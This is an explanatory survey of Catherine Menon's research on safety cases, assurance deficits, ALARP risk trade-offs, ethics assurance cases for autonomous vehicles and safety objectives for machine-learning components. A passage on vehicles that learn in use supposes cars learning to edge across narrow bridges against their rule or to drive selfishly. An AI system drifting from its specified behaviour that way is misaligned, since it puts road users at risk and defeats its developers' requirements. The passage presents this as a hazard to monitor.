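# Catherine Menon on safety cases and assurance arguments for machine-learning components

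## Safety cases and the question of sufficient evidence, 2009–2010

Catherine Menon is a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire who works on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems. Much of her research concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, among other things. Machine learning makes these arguments harder to write. A learned component, such as the part of a self-driving car that picks out pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data, so there are no hand-written rules for an engineer to check. Menon came to this problem from conventional software, and her first papers on such software are about how much evidence a supplier of defence software needs before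 anyone should believe that the software is safe.

Menon is a principal lecturer. According to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 110* (2025), she previously worked as a safety-critical systems engineer in the defence and nuclear sectors. She sits on two British Standards Institution committees that contribute to international robotics standards and to BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots. She also belongs to an IEEE working group on fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous systems and is a founding member of the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club. Her University of Hertfordshire profile lists her main interests as the interaction between safety, security, ethics and trust in AI systems used by the public, and the role of creativity in constructing assurance arguments (the claims and reasoning that connect evidence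 to a conclusion about a system).

### A small safety case

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Their modern form dates from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at the consultancy Adelard, both later employers of Menon, turned the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument into methods for engineers.

Take an invented example. A supplier has written the software for an electronic braking controller. The software reads the position of the brake pedal and commands the pressure at each wheel. The supplier's work starts from hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to harm, and an obvious one here is that the brakes release while the driver is still pressing the pedal. (The hazard is the release, not the crash. On an empty road nothing may come of it.)

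The supplier then carries out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, their causes and their effects. In one common technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each function of the system and asks what would happen if it occurred late, early or not at all. Suppose the team discovers that the pedal sensor's signal can drop out for a moment, and that the software would treat the gap as the driver lifting their foot. The team then writes a safety requirement that, when the signal disappears, the controller must hold the last pressure until a second sensor confirms that the pedal has come up.

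The top claim of the safety case is that the controller's software is acceptably safe for use in passenger cars on public roads. Two sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover every way in which the software could release the brakes | The record of the HAZOP, and a review of it by engineers from another firm | The team took every function through every question, and people with no stake in the design looked for gaps |
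| The finished software meets those requirements | Results of 2,000 tests with deliberate sensor faults, and a mathematical analysis of the code | The tests ran on the real hardware, and the analysis covers inputs that the tests left out |

Engineers often draw the argument in a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that breaks one claim into several, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. A good diagram lets a reader see at once which evidence supports which claim, but no notation can establish whether that evidence is any good.

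### Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4

According to *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, most standards for critical software used to set out development processes for different integrity levels (grades of how much safety depends on the software), and suppliers showed that their software was fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard. The UK Ministry of Defence abandoned this approach in Issue 3 of its Defence Standard 00-56. In *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Hamilton presents the change as a move from mandated processes to explicit arguments, giving suppliers more flexibility. Issue 4, of June 2007, clarified the text and kept the new approach.

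The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the mandatory part of Issue 4, requires a contractor to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument and evidence must be commensurate with the system's risk, its complexity and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. The contractor must keep checking the case against data from use and act if the data refute it. Later issues have replaced Issue 4, but the ministry's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) keeps the definition of a safety case word for word.

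The ministry did not specify how to comply. Unlike a requirement to test every branch of the code, the requirement to be "compelling" gave neither the supplier nor the official who had to accept the result a clear point at which the work was finished. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS 00-56* (2010), by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, cites the practical example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where the ministry's project team struggled to determine whether the engine-control and cockpit-display software were safe. The ministry asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a research programme at York, for guidance.

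### Judging whether evidence is enough

Menon first addressed the sufficiency of evidence in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4: Towards Evidence-based Safety Standards* (2009), written with Richard Hawkins and John McDermid. They call it one of the subtlest questions in constructing a safety argument. They present a framework for assessing the assurance of evidence and of claims, with a vocabulary for the factors that influence assurance, and work through sample discussions in which those factors interact. Distinguishing evidence from claims is helpful here because a flawless test report can be cited for a claim that it does not support.

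The same three authors turned this line of work into guidance within months: the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software in the Context of DS 00-56* (2009) came out that August. Tim Kelly joined them for the 2010 overview, which defines assurance as justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim. In the overview, every software safety case has to deal with four things:

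- Requirements validity: the safety requirements are complete and accurate enough to control what the software contributes to hazards.
- Requirements satisfaction: the software meets them.
- Requirements traceability: an engineer can follow each requirement up to a hazard and down through the design to the code.
- Software quality: the software is free of intrinsic errors, such as division by zero, and the developers have kept proper control of versions.

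No supplier will have complete knowledge on all four, because a vast amount of information might bear on the safety of a piece of software. Menon and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit, meaning an uncertainty or lack of information that affects assurance. Deficits arise as the supplier builds the argument, because each decision about how to word a claim, what to assume and which evidence to collect leaves something out. The missing information might also turn out to be counter-evidence that contradicts the claim.

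They weigh a deficit by having the supplier assess first how much the safety argument depends on the claim in question, and then how much the missing information would change confidence in that claim. Together these determine whether the deficit's impact is intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. An intolerable deficit has too great an impact to be justified, while a broadly acceptable one has a negligible impact and needs no further work. A supplier may leave a tolerable deficit in place only if the cost of closing it is out of proportion to the impact of leaving it open. The classes are the same as those British engineers apply to risk under the rule that it must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so they suggest the name ACARP, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable".

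The analogy is weak in one respect, because an engineer has at least some estimate of a risk's size but, to weigh a deficit, must judge what the missing information would be worth without having it. The authors allow that a formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, but think qualitative judgement will often serve better. They also insist that this judgement depends on the system, since the same missing information can be negligible in one and intolerable in another. They therefore warn that none of the five argument patterns in their catalogue, which are reusable outlines for the main parts of a software safety argument, is sufficient in itself.

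About half of the overview concerns who makes these judgements and answers for them. At each decision point, managers can let the project proceed, let it proceed with extra safety work, send it back to repeat some steps, or stop it. They must record who took part in the decision. Before accepting an argument, they should check that the supplier has looked for counter-evidence and that the evidence is trustworthy, applicable and sufficiently diverse. A project with a deficit that nobody expects to justify goes into a "containment" phase, where managers look for a remedy outside the original plan, such as a safeguard elsewhere in the system.

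Two of York's researchers broke trustworthiness and applicability down further. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, ask of any item whether evidence of its type could support the claim, whether this particular item does, and whether anyone can trust the item to be what it appears to be. Put those questions to the 2,000 fault tests on the braking controller:

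- Type. Tests can show that the controller held the pressure in each dropout that the testers tried. They cannot speak for the dropouts that nobody tried.
- Relevance and context. Did the testers run the version that will go into the cars? Did they assume that no other program in the car can overwrite the controller's memory, and is that so?
- Coverage. Suppose every simulated dropout lasted less than a fifth of a second. A corroded connector could fail for longer.
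- Depth. The tests exercise the whole controller, so they are poor support for a claim about the structure of the code.
- Trustworthiness. If the programmers ran their own tests, the results lack independence. If someone wrote down the wrong expected pressure, the controller may have passed by doing the wrong thing.

The lack of long dropouts in the tests is an assurance deficit. Much of the argument depends on the claim this affects, and another day of testing costs little, so the supplier can hardly justify leaving the gap. The same gap would matter less in a car with an independent hydraulic backup. The supplier should not repeat the short tests and call the result diverse evidence. Hawkins and Kelly count extra evidence as a remedy only if it covers something the existing evidence cannot, as the mathematical analysis might here.

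### The four principles and the matter of confidence

The 2010 overview has a close relative in a short list of principles that many British safety engineers now know as "4+1". Menon is not one of its authors. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, extracted the list from standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment, and argue that it holds in every domain. In plain words, the principles require engineers to:

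1. define software safety requirements that address what the software contributes to system hazards;
2. maintain the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones;
3. satisfy the requirements;
4. identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

The second principle requires more than the traceability in the 2010 guidance, and a 1993 accident shows why. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. A sound safety requirement prohibited certain braking devices from deploying in the air. The designers had translated "on the ground" into conditions that software could check: more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for one of the devices, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The crew had banked the aircraft for a cross-wind that was not there, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel on the wet runway did not spin up. The software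 therefore treated the aircraft as still flying. Two people died. The requirement could be traced all the way to the code, and the software met its specification, but the detailed conditions no longer matched the requirement's original meaning.

The fourth principle covers problems that no requirement anticipates. The flight software on a Boeing 777 had correctly stopped using a faulty accelerometer, but a restart erased the record of the fault. When the backup also failed years later, on a 2005 flight out of Perth, the software went back to the faulty accelerometer, and the pilot had to disengage the autopilot to get the aircraft home.

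The "+1" principle is that confidence in the other four should be commensurate with the software's contribution to risk. Hawkins and colleagues compare two systems to illustrate this. The 777's primary flight computer has no backup, so it needed the highest level of assurance. The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station has an independent hard-wired backup, so its software could have a lower level of assurance.

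The York papers do not quite agree on how much confidence is enough for the most critical software. In *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, an earlier version with five principles, Hawkins and Kelly demand "absolute assurance" and no remaining uncertainty for such software. But in the 2010 overview, they and their co-authors hold that absolute certainty is not normally possible. The 2010 position is more credible, and the notion of a justified deficit makes no sense without it.

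### An objection from the United States

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines the arguments for basing regulation on them, and she summarised her objections in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that their reviewers share this bias. Regulators would also need an impractical amount of expertise to judge each safety case on its merits. She prefers prescriptive rules based on historical precedent.

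Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson of the Noetic Group calls this a "bold statement" and attributes much of the attention Leveson's paper received to it. The evidence on accident rates is thin either way. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there is an empirical basis for preferring goals or prescriptions, and drew no definitive conclusion.

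One reply to the charge of bias is that bad practice is at fault. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) concedes that a case written after the fact, as a paperwork exercise, is prone to confirmation bias and of little value, and treats this as a reason to make the case part of the design work. Menon and her co-authors had already required a search for counter-evidence, but this is only a partial remedy because the supplier does the searching. Issue 4 provides for an independent safety auditor, but leaves the appointment to the ministry's discretion. Leveson's objection therefore still has some force, although her alternative needs a body of precedent, and a new technology has little.

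### What learned components strain

All of this guidance assumes software that people design in layers. An engineer can trace "hold the pressure when the signal disappears" from the hazard analysis to a module and then to particular lines of code. If the car uses a neural network to decide from camera images when to brake for a pedestrian, the engineers can state the top requirement, but they cannot break it down into requirements on millions of numerical weights. They also have no intermediate document in which a colleague could spot a slip in meaning like the one at Warsaw. The framework by Hawkins and Kelly lists only formal analysis and manual design review as typical evidence for this step, and both need a specification or a design.

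The validity of the requirements is also harder to establish. Nobody has a complete written definition of what a pedestrian looks like, and in practice the training images stand in for one. A network can be free of every intrinsic error on the 2010 list and still fail to detect a person in a wheelchair. Testing is still possible, but coverage is much harder to judge when the inputs are street scenes rather than sensor dropouts of various lengths. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written at Adelard for the ministry's research laboratory, keeps the familiar arguments about requirements and hazard analysis and adds a safety monitor for the learned component.

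They also include a template for adaptation and change over time. The 2009 York guidance covered software only up to initial acceptance and left software in service for later work. That was reasonable for a braking controller with fixed code, but if the supplier retrains a network after delivery, the old test results are for a different version from the one in the car.

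## Risk trade-offs and the ethics of autonomous vehicles, 2013–2019

Menon next worked on ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), the risk rule that the 2010 guidance was modelled on. Two designs can both meet this rule but endanger different people, and she came to treat the choice between them as an ethical decision that developers should write down and defend. With Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at York, she developed this idea into an "ethics assurance case" for autonomous vehicles.

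### What ALARP leaves open

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *ALARP "at a glance"*, takes its definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. Whoever is responsible for a risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE's inspectors usually decide by comparing a site with recognised good practice. There may be none for a new technology, in which case the risk and the sacrifice have to be weighed from first principles.

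In *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, all then at Adelard, looked at how engineers argue that they have met the rule. In safety cases from several industries, they found that suppliers commonly show that the risk from each hazard is ALARP and conclude that the risk from the whole system is too. Suppliers typically gave no justification for that step, which can fail in several ways. They may have missed a hazard or counted one source of risk twice. A precaution against one risk may increase another, as when a measure against fire on a submarine makes drowning more likely. A tool may be too expensive for one system but worth its price across several. An operator who could deal with any one of five hazards may be overwhelmed when they arise together.

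They also put the rule into an informal mathematical form. Suppose a design has total risk R and cost C. It is ALARP unless some alternative has a lower risk R′ and either costs no more or satisfies

(R − R′) / (C′ − C) > f

where C′ is the alternative's cost and f is the least risk reduction per pound that would make the extra spending compulsory. Treating f as a constant is a simplification, because HSE allows the disproportion to grow with the size of the risk. What matters more here is that the comparison uses only the total. If two designs have the same total risk and the same cost, they pass or fail together, however differently they spread the risk among people.

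Menon and Alexander (2019), in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, give the example of a car's object detection. Developers can make it more sensitive so that it misses fewer people, but the car will then also brake for "phantom" objects, and this erratic driving can itself cause a collision. The more sensitive setting protects pedestrians but puts much of the added risk on the passengers and the driver behind. Both settings might reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

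### Ten risk profiles

Menon uses the term "risk profile" for a stated policy for choosing between such designs. In the 2013 paper, she and her colleagues describe two. Under "fairness in improvement", developers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. This suits cases where one group may justifiably face more risk than another, such as nuclear plant workers compared with the public. Under "fairness in outcome", developers try to bring all risks to a similar level, so they put most of their effort into reducing the highest. Menon and colleagues suggest this where one group bears a disproportionate share of the risk without justification.

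In the manuscript they first submitted for the 2019 paper, Menon and Alexander expand the two profiles to ten. These profiles fall into six groups according to what determines the priority.

| What sets the priority | Profiles | Example of a developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| How likely or severe the harm is | Likelihood; severity | Steady driving, for fewer accidents of any kind; or more sensitive detection, for fewer fatal ones |
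| Who might suffer it | Exposure | Detecting and avoiding children ahead of adults |
| Where it occurs | Local; global | Smooth traffic inside the area where the vehicles operate; or less disruption outside it |
| When it occurs | Time-critical; long-term benefit | For long-term benefit, an early launch that costs some lives now and saves more later |
| What causes it | Risk causes | A component with better security updates over one with better diagnostic accuracy |
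| How the risks compare | Fairness in improvement; fairness in outcome | A similar gain for everyone; or extra protection for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |

The likelihood and severity profiles call for opposite trade-offs in the object detector. A developer who wants fewer minor collisions accepts an occasional missed object in exchange for smooth driving, while one who wants fewer deaths accepts the false alarms. Developers may also combine profiles. For instance, they might combine exposure with fairness in outcome to reduce the number of poor people in road accidents, reasoning that poorer people are more likely to be walking or cycling than riding in an autonomous car.

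The list of ten profiles is best read as a first attempt. The long-term benefit profile does not fit the original purpose of choosing among designs that are all ALARP, since a vehicle launched early may not be ALARP at launch. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that accepting a higher short-term risk is not current good practice and would need its own justification. Their example for the time-critical profile seems backwards. The profile gives priority to avoiding immediate harm, but the developers in the example choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now over one that may damage the environment later. In the revised paper, Menon and Alexander dropped the list as beyond the paper's scope and left a taxonomy of profiles for future work with industry.

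An invented example illustrates the two fairness profiles. Human driving in a region kills 60 passengers and 40 pedestrians a year. Several autonomous car designs would each halve total deaths at the same cost, but the cost of reducing deaths below 50 would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

| | Passenger deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 60 | 40 | 100 |
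| Equal reduction (fairness in improvement) | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Equal outcome (fairness in outcome) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Same proportions as human driving | 30 | 20 | 50 |

All three designs meet the standard of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but the choice between equal reduction and equal outcome determines whether ten of the people killed each year are passengers or pedestrians.

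The last row is there because of an error in an earlier paper. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, define fairness in improvement as a similar absolute reduction in every risk. They then write that the risks will keep a similar proportion to one another as under a human driver. But equal reductions change the ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths from 3:2 to 7:3. Keeping the ratio would require 30 passenger and 20 pedestrian deaths. This matters in practice because they recommend the profile to developers who want to leave the relative distribution of risk as it is, and the profile would change it. The 2019 paper keeps the absolute definition but no longer links it to imitating a human driver.

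### Risk transfer and consent

Each of the three designs is safer than human driving for both groups. A fourth design that killed 5 passengers and 45 pedestrians would also halve total deaths, but it would kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. Menon and Alexander call this risk transfer, and argue that developers must justify it explicitly even when overall risk falls. They compare it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers overall mortality but harms a few vulnerable people.

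In 2018 they also counted an increase in a group's share of the risk as a transfer. By that test, even the equal-outcome design needs a justification, because pedestrians' share of the deaths rises from 40% to 50%, although fewer of them die. The larger share seems a weaker ground for complaint. A pedestrian might more reasonably object that a design with only 15 pedestrian deaths was available at the same price.

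Menon and Alexander were responding partly to an argument for putting autonomous vehicles on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. Studies by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that this would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years compared with a more cautious policy. Menon and Alexander reply that the total obscures who dies. They also wanted to move the discussion beyond the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, had already argued that vehicles distribute risk constantly, and that the risk imposed on road users should depend on how vulnerable they are, whether they take the risk voluntarily and whether they consent to it.

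On consent, Menon and Alexander argue that developers have a duty to explain their trade-offs to the public. If a car puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups should know. People also need an accurate idea of the risk, and their existing attitudes differ. A Singaporean study they cite found high-income city dwellers more willing to accept the risks of autonomous vehicles. Another study found people on low incomes more likely to trust a machine than to question the engineering behind it.

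The revised paper concedes that nobody has asked pedestrians to consent to the risk from human drivers either. There is still a reason to ask more of a manufacturer, because it settles the trade-off in advance for a whole fleet and, once the car does all the driving, owns nearly all of the driving risk without being exposed to it. But disclosing the trade-off does not secure consent, because a pedestrian who learns that a car favours its passengers can refuse the risk only by staying off the street.

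### The ethics assurance case

In *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Menon and Alexander (2017) argue that a safety case is deficient if it does not address the ethics behind its decisions about harm. They propose a companion document, an assurance argument that the vehicle's behaviour is ethically appropriate for where people use it.

The argument depends on a distinction between engineering ethics and implemented ethics. Engineering ethics are the professional standards that developers follow, such as honesty, rigour and respect for the law. Implemented ethics are the priorities built into the vehicle's behaviour. For example, a car in the middle lane, with a truck on one side and a small car on the other, can keep closer to the small car, which would be safer for its own passengers to hit, or closer to the truck, whose occupants would be better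 protected in a collision. Equally scrupulous engineers could build either behaviour, so their good professional conduct doesn't show which one is right.

The 2017 version had three claims under the main one. The 2018 paper had five, and the 2019 paper kept that structure. Menon and Alexander tied the claims to four principles adapted from those for software safety. Under these principles, developers define the ethics requirements, maintain their intent in the detailed design, satisfy them, and deal with behaviour that conflicts with them. The 2018 paper also summarised the SASWG's position on ethics at the time.

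- A1: The developers adequately define their engineering ethics and adhere to them throughout the project. This partly supports the principle that requirements be satisfied. The maker could cite audits, development records and processes that follow a professional code. Without this claim, nobody has much reason to trust the test reports cited elsewhere.
- B1: The developers have adequately specified the implemented ethics, which comply with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place of use. This supports the principle that requirements be defined. Evidence may come from regulations, public consultations, academic work and earlier designs. The car need not drive like a human, but it should act as people might plausibly expect of an autonomous vehicle. Here the maker has to defend equal outcomes as a goal.
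- C1: The intent of the implemented ethics survives translation into design requirements and decisions about risk. This supports the principle of maintained intent. The maker states a risk profile, derives requirements from it and refers to the safety case for evidence that the design meets them. Fairness in outcome might become a minimum detection rate for pedestrians at night.
- D1: The vehicle satisfies the implemented ethics requirements. This provides the rest of the support for the principle that requirements be satisfied. The maker describes acceptable behaviour in plain language, tests for it, and traces each ethical requirement to the tests that cover it.
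- E1: The developers identify conflicts between the vehicle's emergent behaviour and its implemented ethics, and mitigate them so far as is reasonably practicable. This supports the principle about conflicting behaviour. The evidence is an analysis of how the environment may change and of what the vehicle may learn.

C1 is the most useful of these because a written risk profile lets a regulator trace a preference for one group's safety to the people who chose it. Without a profile, that preference is usually hidden in a detection threshold or a choice of sensor. The authors acknowledged in 2017 that a risk profile deals only with safety, whereas implemented ethics also cover matters such as courteous driving and the environment. A maker who promised to protect pedestrians' privacy would need another way to build that promise into the design.

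The revised 2019 paper adds a seven-phase process for filling in the template. Concerns about the developers' engineering ethics can stop a project in the first phase. If the finished vehicle fails its ethical tests, the developers go back to the requirements. The last phase is withdrawal from service, which may happen for ethical, legal or technical reasons.

### Vehicles that learn in use

In 2018 Menon and Alexander observed that automation moves decisions from a moment of extreme stress to the calm of a development office. The public may therefore expect better decisions from an engineer than from a driver about to crash. This reasoning works only if engineers fix the vehicle's behaviour in advance, so Menon and Alexander set aside systems with "dynamic machine learning", which go on learning in use, as infeasible in the short term. They warned in the same paper that machine learning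 could lead to unforeseen interactions between systems, but their claim E1 required only a comparison between the system's behaviour and its implemented ethics.

By 2019 they had extended the fourth principle to cover behaviour that emerges from adaptive algorithms or a changing environment. Under E1, developers had to carry out a gap analysis between the behaviour that vehicles might learn and the behaviour "hard-coded" or scripted at deployment. For example, a car might leave the factory with a rule to give way on narrow bridges, then learn over several months that edging forward gets it across sooner. A similar possibility in the revised paper is that vehicles may learn to drive selfishly and cause congestion across the road network. In the sixth phase of the process, developers monitor deployed vehicles for such changes. If they find a breach of the ethical requirements, they return to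 the second phase and reconsider the norms for the vehicle's use.

This was an improvement, but it leaves a lot for developers to work out. An analysis before deployment can cover only the behaviour that somebody anticipated, and monitoring detects the rest only after it has happened on a public road. Menon and Alexander set no limit on how far behaviour may drift and no deadline for a developer to respond.

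The comparison also assumes that the car's original behaviour was scripted. If a car learned to drive from training data before it was sold, developers have no script to compare with what it learns later and would have to use its test record or its requirements instead. E1 therefore suits a conventionally programmed car that adapts in use better than it suits a car built around a trained network. None of the five claims deals specifically with training data.

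### Motives, confidence and later work

The template lets developers give self-interested motives, such as wanting fewer accidents to protect the company's reputation, as long as they comply with human rights law. Menon and Alexander defend this in the submitted manuscript as a deliberate decision, because they wanted the case to represent all the relevant ethical considerations, "rather than simply those which are the most palatable to stakeholders". A self-interested company would still have to justify its priorities under B1, where its argument would probably be weak. Even so, its car's behaviour might be acceptable, because people may welcome a steady driving style whatever the reason for it.

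This defence is sensible up to a point. An argument template that accepted only altruism would encourage companies to hide their other reasons, which they do have, since surveys cited in the paper found that potential customers prefer a car that puts its passengers first. But the evidence about motives comes from the company, which can easily describe a commercial choice as a concern for comfort. Reviewers can check whether the design follows the stated profile, but they have no comparable way to check whether the stated motive is the real one.

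A more serious gap is the lack of an ethical counterpart to the confidence principle, the "+1" that ties the amount of assurance to the risk. In 2018 the authors suggested that such a counterpart might concern proportionality, but considered it beyond the scope of their work. In 2019 they wrote that the principle had no immediate analogue in ethics, though in the revised paper they proposed further study of what gives the public confidence in a vehicle's ethics. Developers therefore have no guidance on whether a claim about avoiding children needs stronger evidence than one about courteous driving. The omission is striking because Menon had herself worked on sufficiency of evidence in 2009 and 2010. The advice to apply the main claim only "so far as is reasonably practicable" is not much help either, because ALARP weighs a risk against a cost and there is no agreed measure of an ethical shortcoming.

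The authors had not tried the template on a working case. The submitted manuscript describes how to select and combine profiles as a complex question for future validation, and the revised paper proposes a case study in the automotive, military or healthcare domain. No manufacturer appears to have published an ethics assurance case based on the template.

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, also extend assurance cases to ethics, and organise the work as reflection, action and justification. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, call that method bottom-up because the people affected help to design the argument. They cite Menon and Alexander's template as a top-down approach that covers a range of ethical concerns in one argument. Their own pattern combines the two approaches.

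The main difference is that Porter and colleagues take a position on what counts as ethical. They hold that using a system is acceptable if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Developers must show that the system brings benefits, does no unjustified harm and respects human autonomy, and then that all of this is distributed equitably, so that no group bears only risk. In the invented example, the car that kills 45 pedestrians would fail this test unless its maker changed the design or found some real benefit or compensation for pedestrians. Under the 2019 template, the maker could at least try to defend the car by appealing to local norms.

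Porter and colleagues also warn against letting self-interested parties with "the deepest pockets" dominate the decision. They replace confidence, the "+1" in the software principles, with transparency, and leave open whether the amount of transparency should increase with the risk. So they do not settle how much evidence is enough either. They too illustrate their pattern with a hypothetical system, a robo-taxi service in a city centre.

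## Guidance on evidence for learned components, 2019–2026

The SASWG, the working group on autonomous systems that Menon helped to found, gave advice on data and neural networks. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* lists what developers should be able to demonstrate about a system that uses machine learning, and suggests evidence for each item. Menon's ethics template, by contrast, had no claim about training data.

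### The group and its editions

In *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, Alexander (2018) set out the group's terms of reference. He wrote that current practices and standards did not adequately address the safety of autonomous systems, and that different industries faced many of the same underlying problems. The first edition of the group's guidance, in 2019, covered only the learned component, and the second, in 2020, added the rest of the system. The third edition (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) drew on several projects' experience with the second and added advice on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on matching evidence to risk.

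The University of York's repository lists Menon as an author of the first edition (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) and the second (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020). She is also one of 33 contributors to the third. The contributors took part as individuals, and the group warns that being listed does not imply agreement with the entire contents. The list also does not show who wrote which part, so the advice described here is the group's rather than Menon's own.

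The Safety Critical Systems Club published the fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024. Its catalogue record gives the working group as author and lists no individuals, so it is unclear whether Menon contributed. The stated aim and scope are the same as in 2022. In one known change, the group removed the appendices comparing its objectives with other guidance and published them separately. It does not plan to update them.

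### Three levels

The 2022 edition has 44 objectives at three levels.

| Level | What it covers | Objectives | In a medical diagnosis system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (COM) | The trained model, with its data, software and hardware | 19 | The program that labels an image benign or malignant |
| Autonomy architecture (ARC) | The parts that connect the model to the rest of the system | 11 | Checks on the supplied image; several classifiers working together |
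| Platform (PLT) | The whole system, the people around it and its environment | 14 | The application that doctors use, with its scanner and patient records |

Work at the computation level mostly prevents faults, while the architecture has to tolerate the faults that remain. At the platform level, developers define safe behaviour and verify that the system achieves it. They do not have to organise a project around these levels, and the group lists methods under each objective only as examples.

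The computation level deals with the problem that nobody can break a safety requirement down into requirements on a network's weights. In the group's view, the training data encode the requirements, but only implicitly, so neither developers nor customers can review them directly. Developers therefore have to argue that a particular dataset captures the behaviour they want. They might examine the data with domain experts and check whether rare but important cases are present.

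### Principles for software that learns

The group chose its computation level in 2018, after comparing six existing ways to organise the evidence. One was "four plus two", which Ashmore and Lennon had proposed in 2017 as an adaptation of the "4+1" software principles. They changed the second principle and added a sixth.

The revised second principle requires the detailed design to embody the intent of the safety requirements, because a trained network has no step-by-step breakdown in which engineers could maintain that intent. The sixth principle applies to software that must behave in ways its developers cannot predict at design time. Under this principle, developers should consider how the software's adaptations will affect its environment.

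Another candidate was the set of ethical principles that Menon and Alexander published in 2017. The group's summary includes the principle that rigour must match the system's contribution to risk. Menon and Alexander set this principle aside in their later papers.

The group preferred a scheme by Faria to both of these. The scheme separates data, task, algorithm, software and hardware, and the group used the other candidates to check it for omissions. Two of the "four plus two" principles did not fit Faria's scheme. The group moved the one about adaptation to the architecture level. It treated the other, which ties confidence to risk, as applying to all assurance work, and gave no advice on how to apply it until 2022.

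### A classifier for medical images

The Safety Critical Systems Club document mentions a benign-or-malignant classifier as an example but does not develop it. Suppose a supplier trains a neural network on 40,000 breast scans from two hospitals, and a third hospital wants to use it. The hospitals and figures are invented, but the methods are mainly the group's.

The supplier first needs a suitable measure of performance. If one scan in 100 shows a cancer, a network that labels every scan benign is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. The group warns about measures that the larger class can dominate, so the supplier should report the share of cancers detected as well as overall accuracy. The group also sees a benefit in testing on entirely independent data, because networks can learn shortcuts. For example, if one of the two hospitals treats most of the serious cases, the network may learn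 to recognise that hospital's scanner.

**Distribution shift (COM1-4).** A year later, the third hospital buys a new scanner whose images have finer detail. The network's inputs now differ meaningfully from its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. To detect it, the supplier can compare batches of new scans with a statistical summary of the training images. For highly critical uses, the group suggests methods that can also detect a shift from a single scan, and tests to confirm that the detection works.

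Any such detector has to trade false alarms against missed changes, and a crude comparison can produce both. Suppliers often add extra examples of rare cancers to the training set, so an ordinary week of patients may look like a shift. If the pixel values are spread evenly around zero, a scanner that exports negatives, with light and dark reversed, will produce the same statistics, so the comparison will miss the change.

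**Test coverage (COM2-5).** Testers of conventional software can count how many branches of the code their tests have run. For a learned component, the group suggests looking at coverage of the inputs and of the model's internal features. For example, three makes of scanner, four grades of breast density and five age bands give 60 combinations, and the supplier can show how many test scans fall into each. The supplier can also record which combinations of artificial neurons the tests activate, though the group cautions that this is not directly equivalent to branch coverage. The scan counts are probably more useful to a hospital, because a doctor can understand what it means if a combination has no test scans.

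The group also recommends tests that negate the requirement. The supplier would test the network on scans of harmless cysts that it should definitely not label malignant, along with scans of clear cancers and scans on which specialists disagree.

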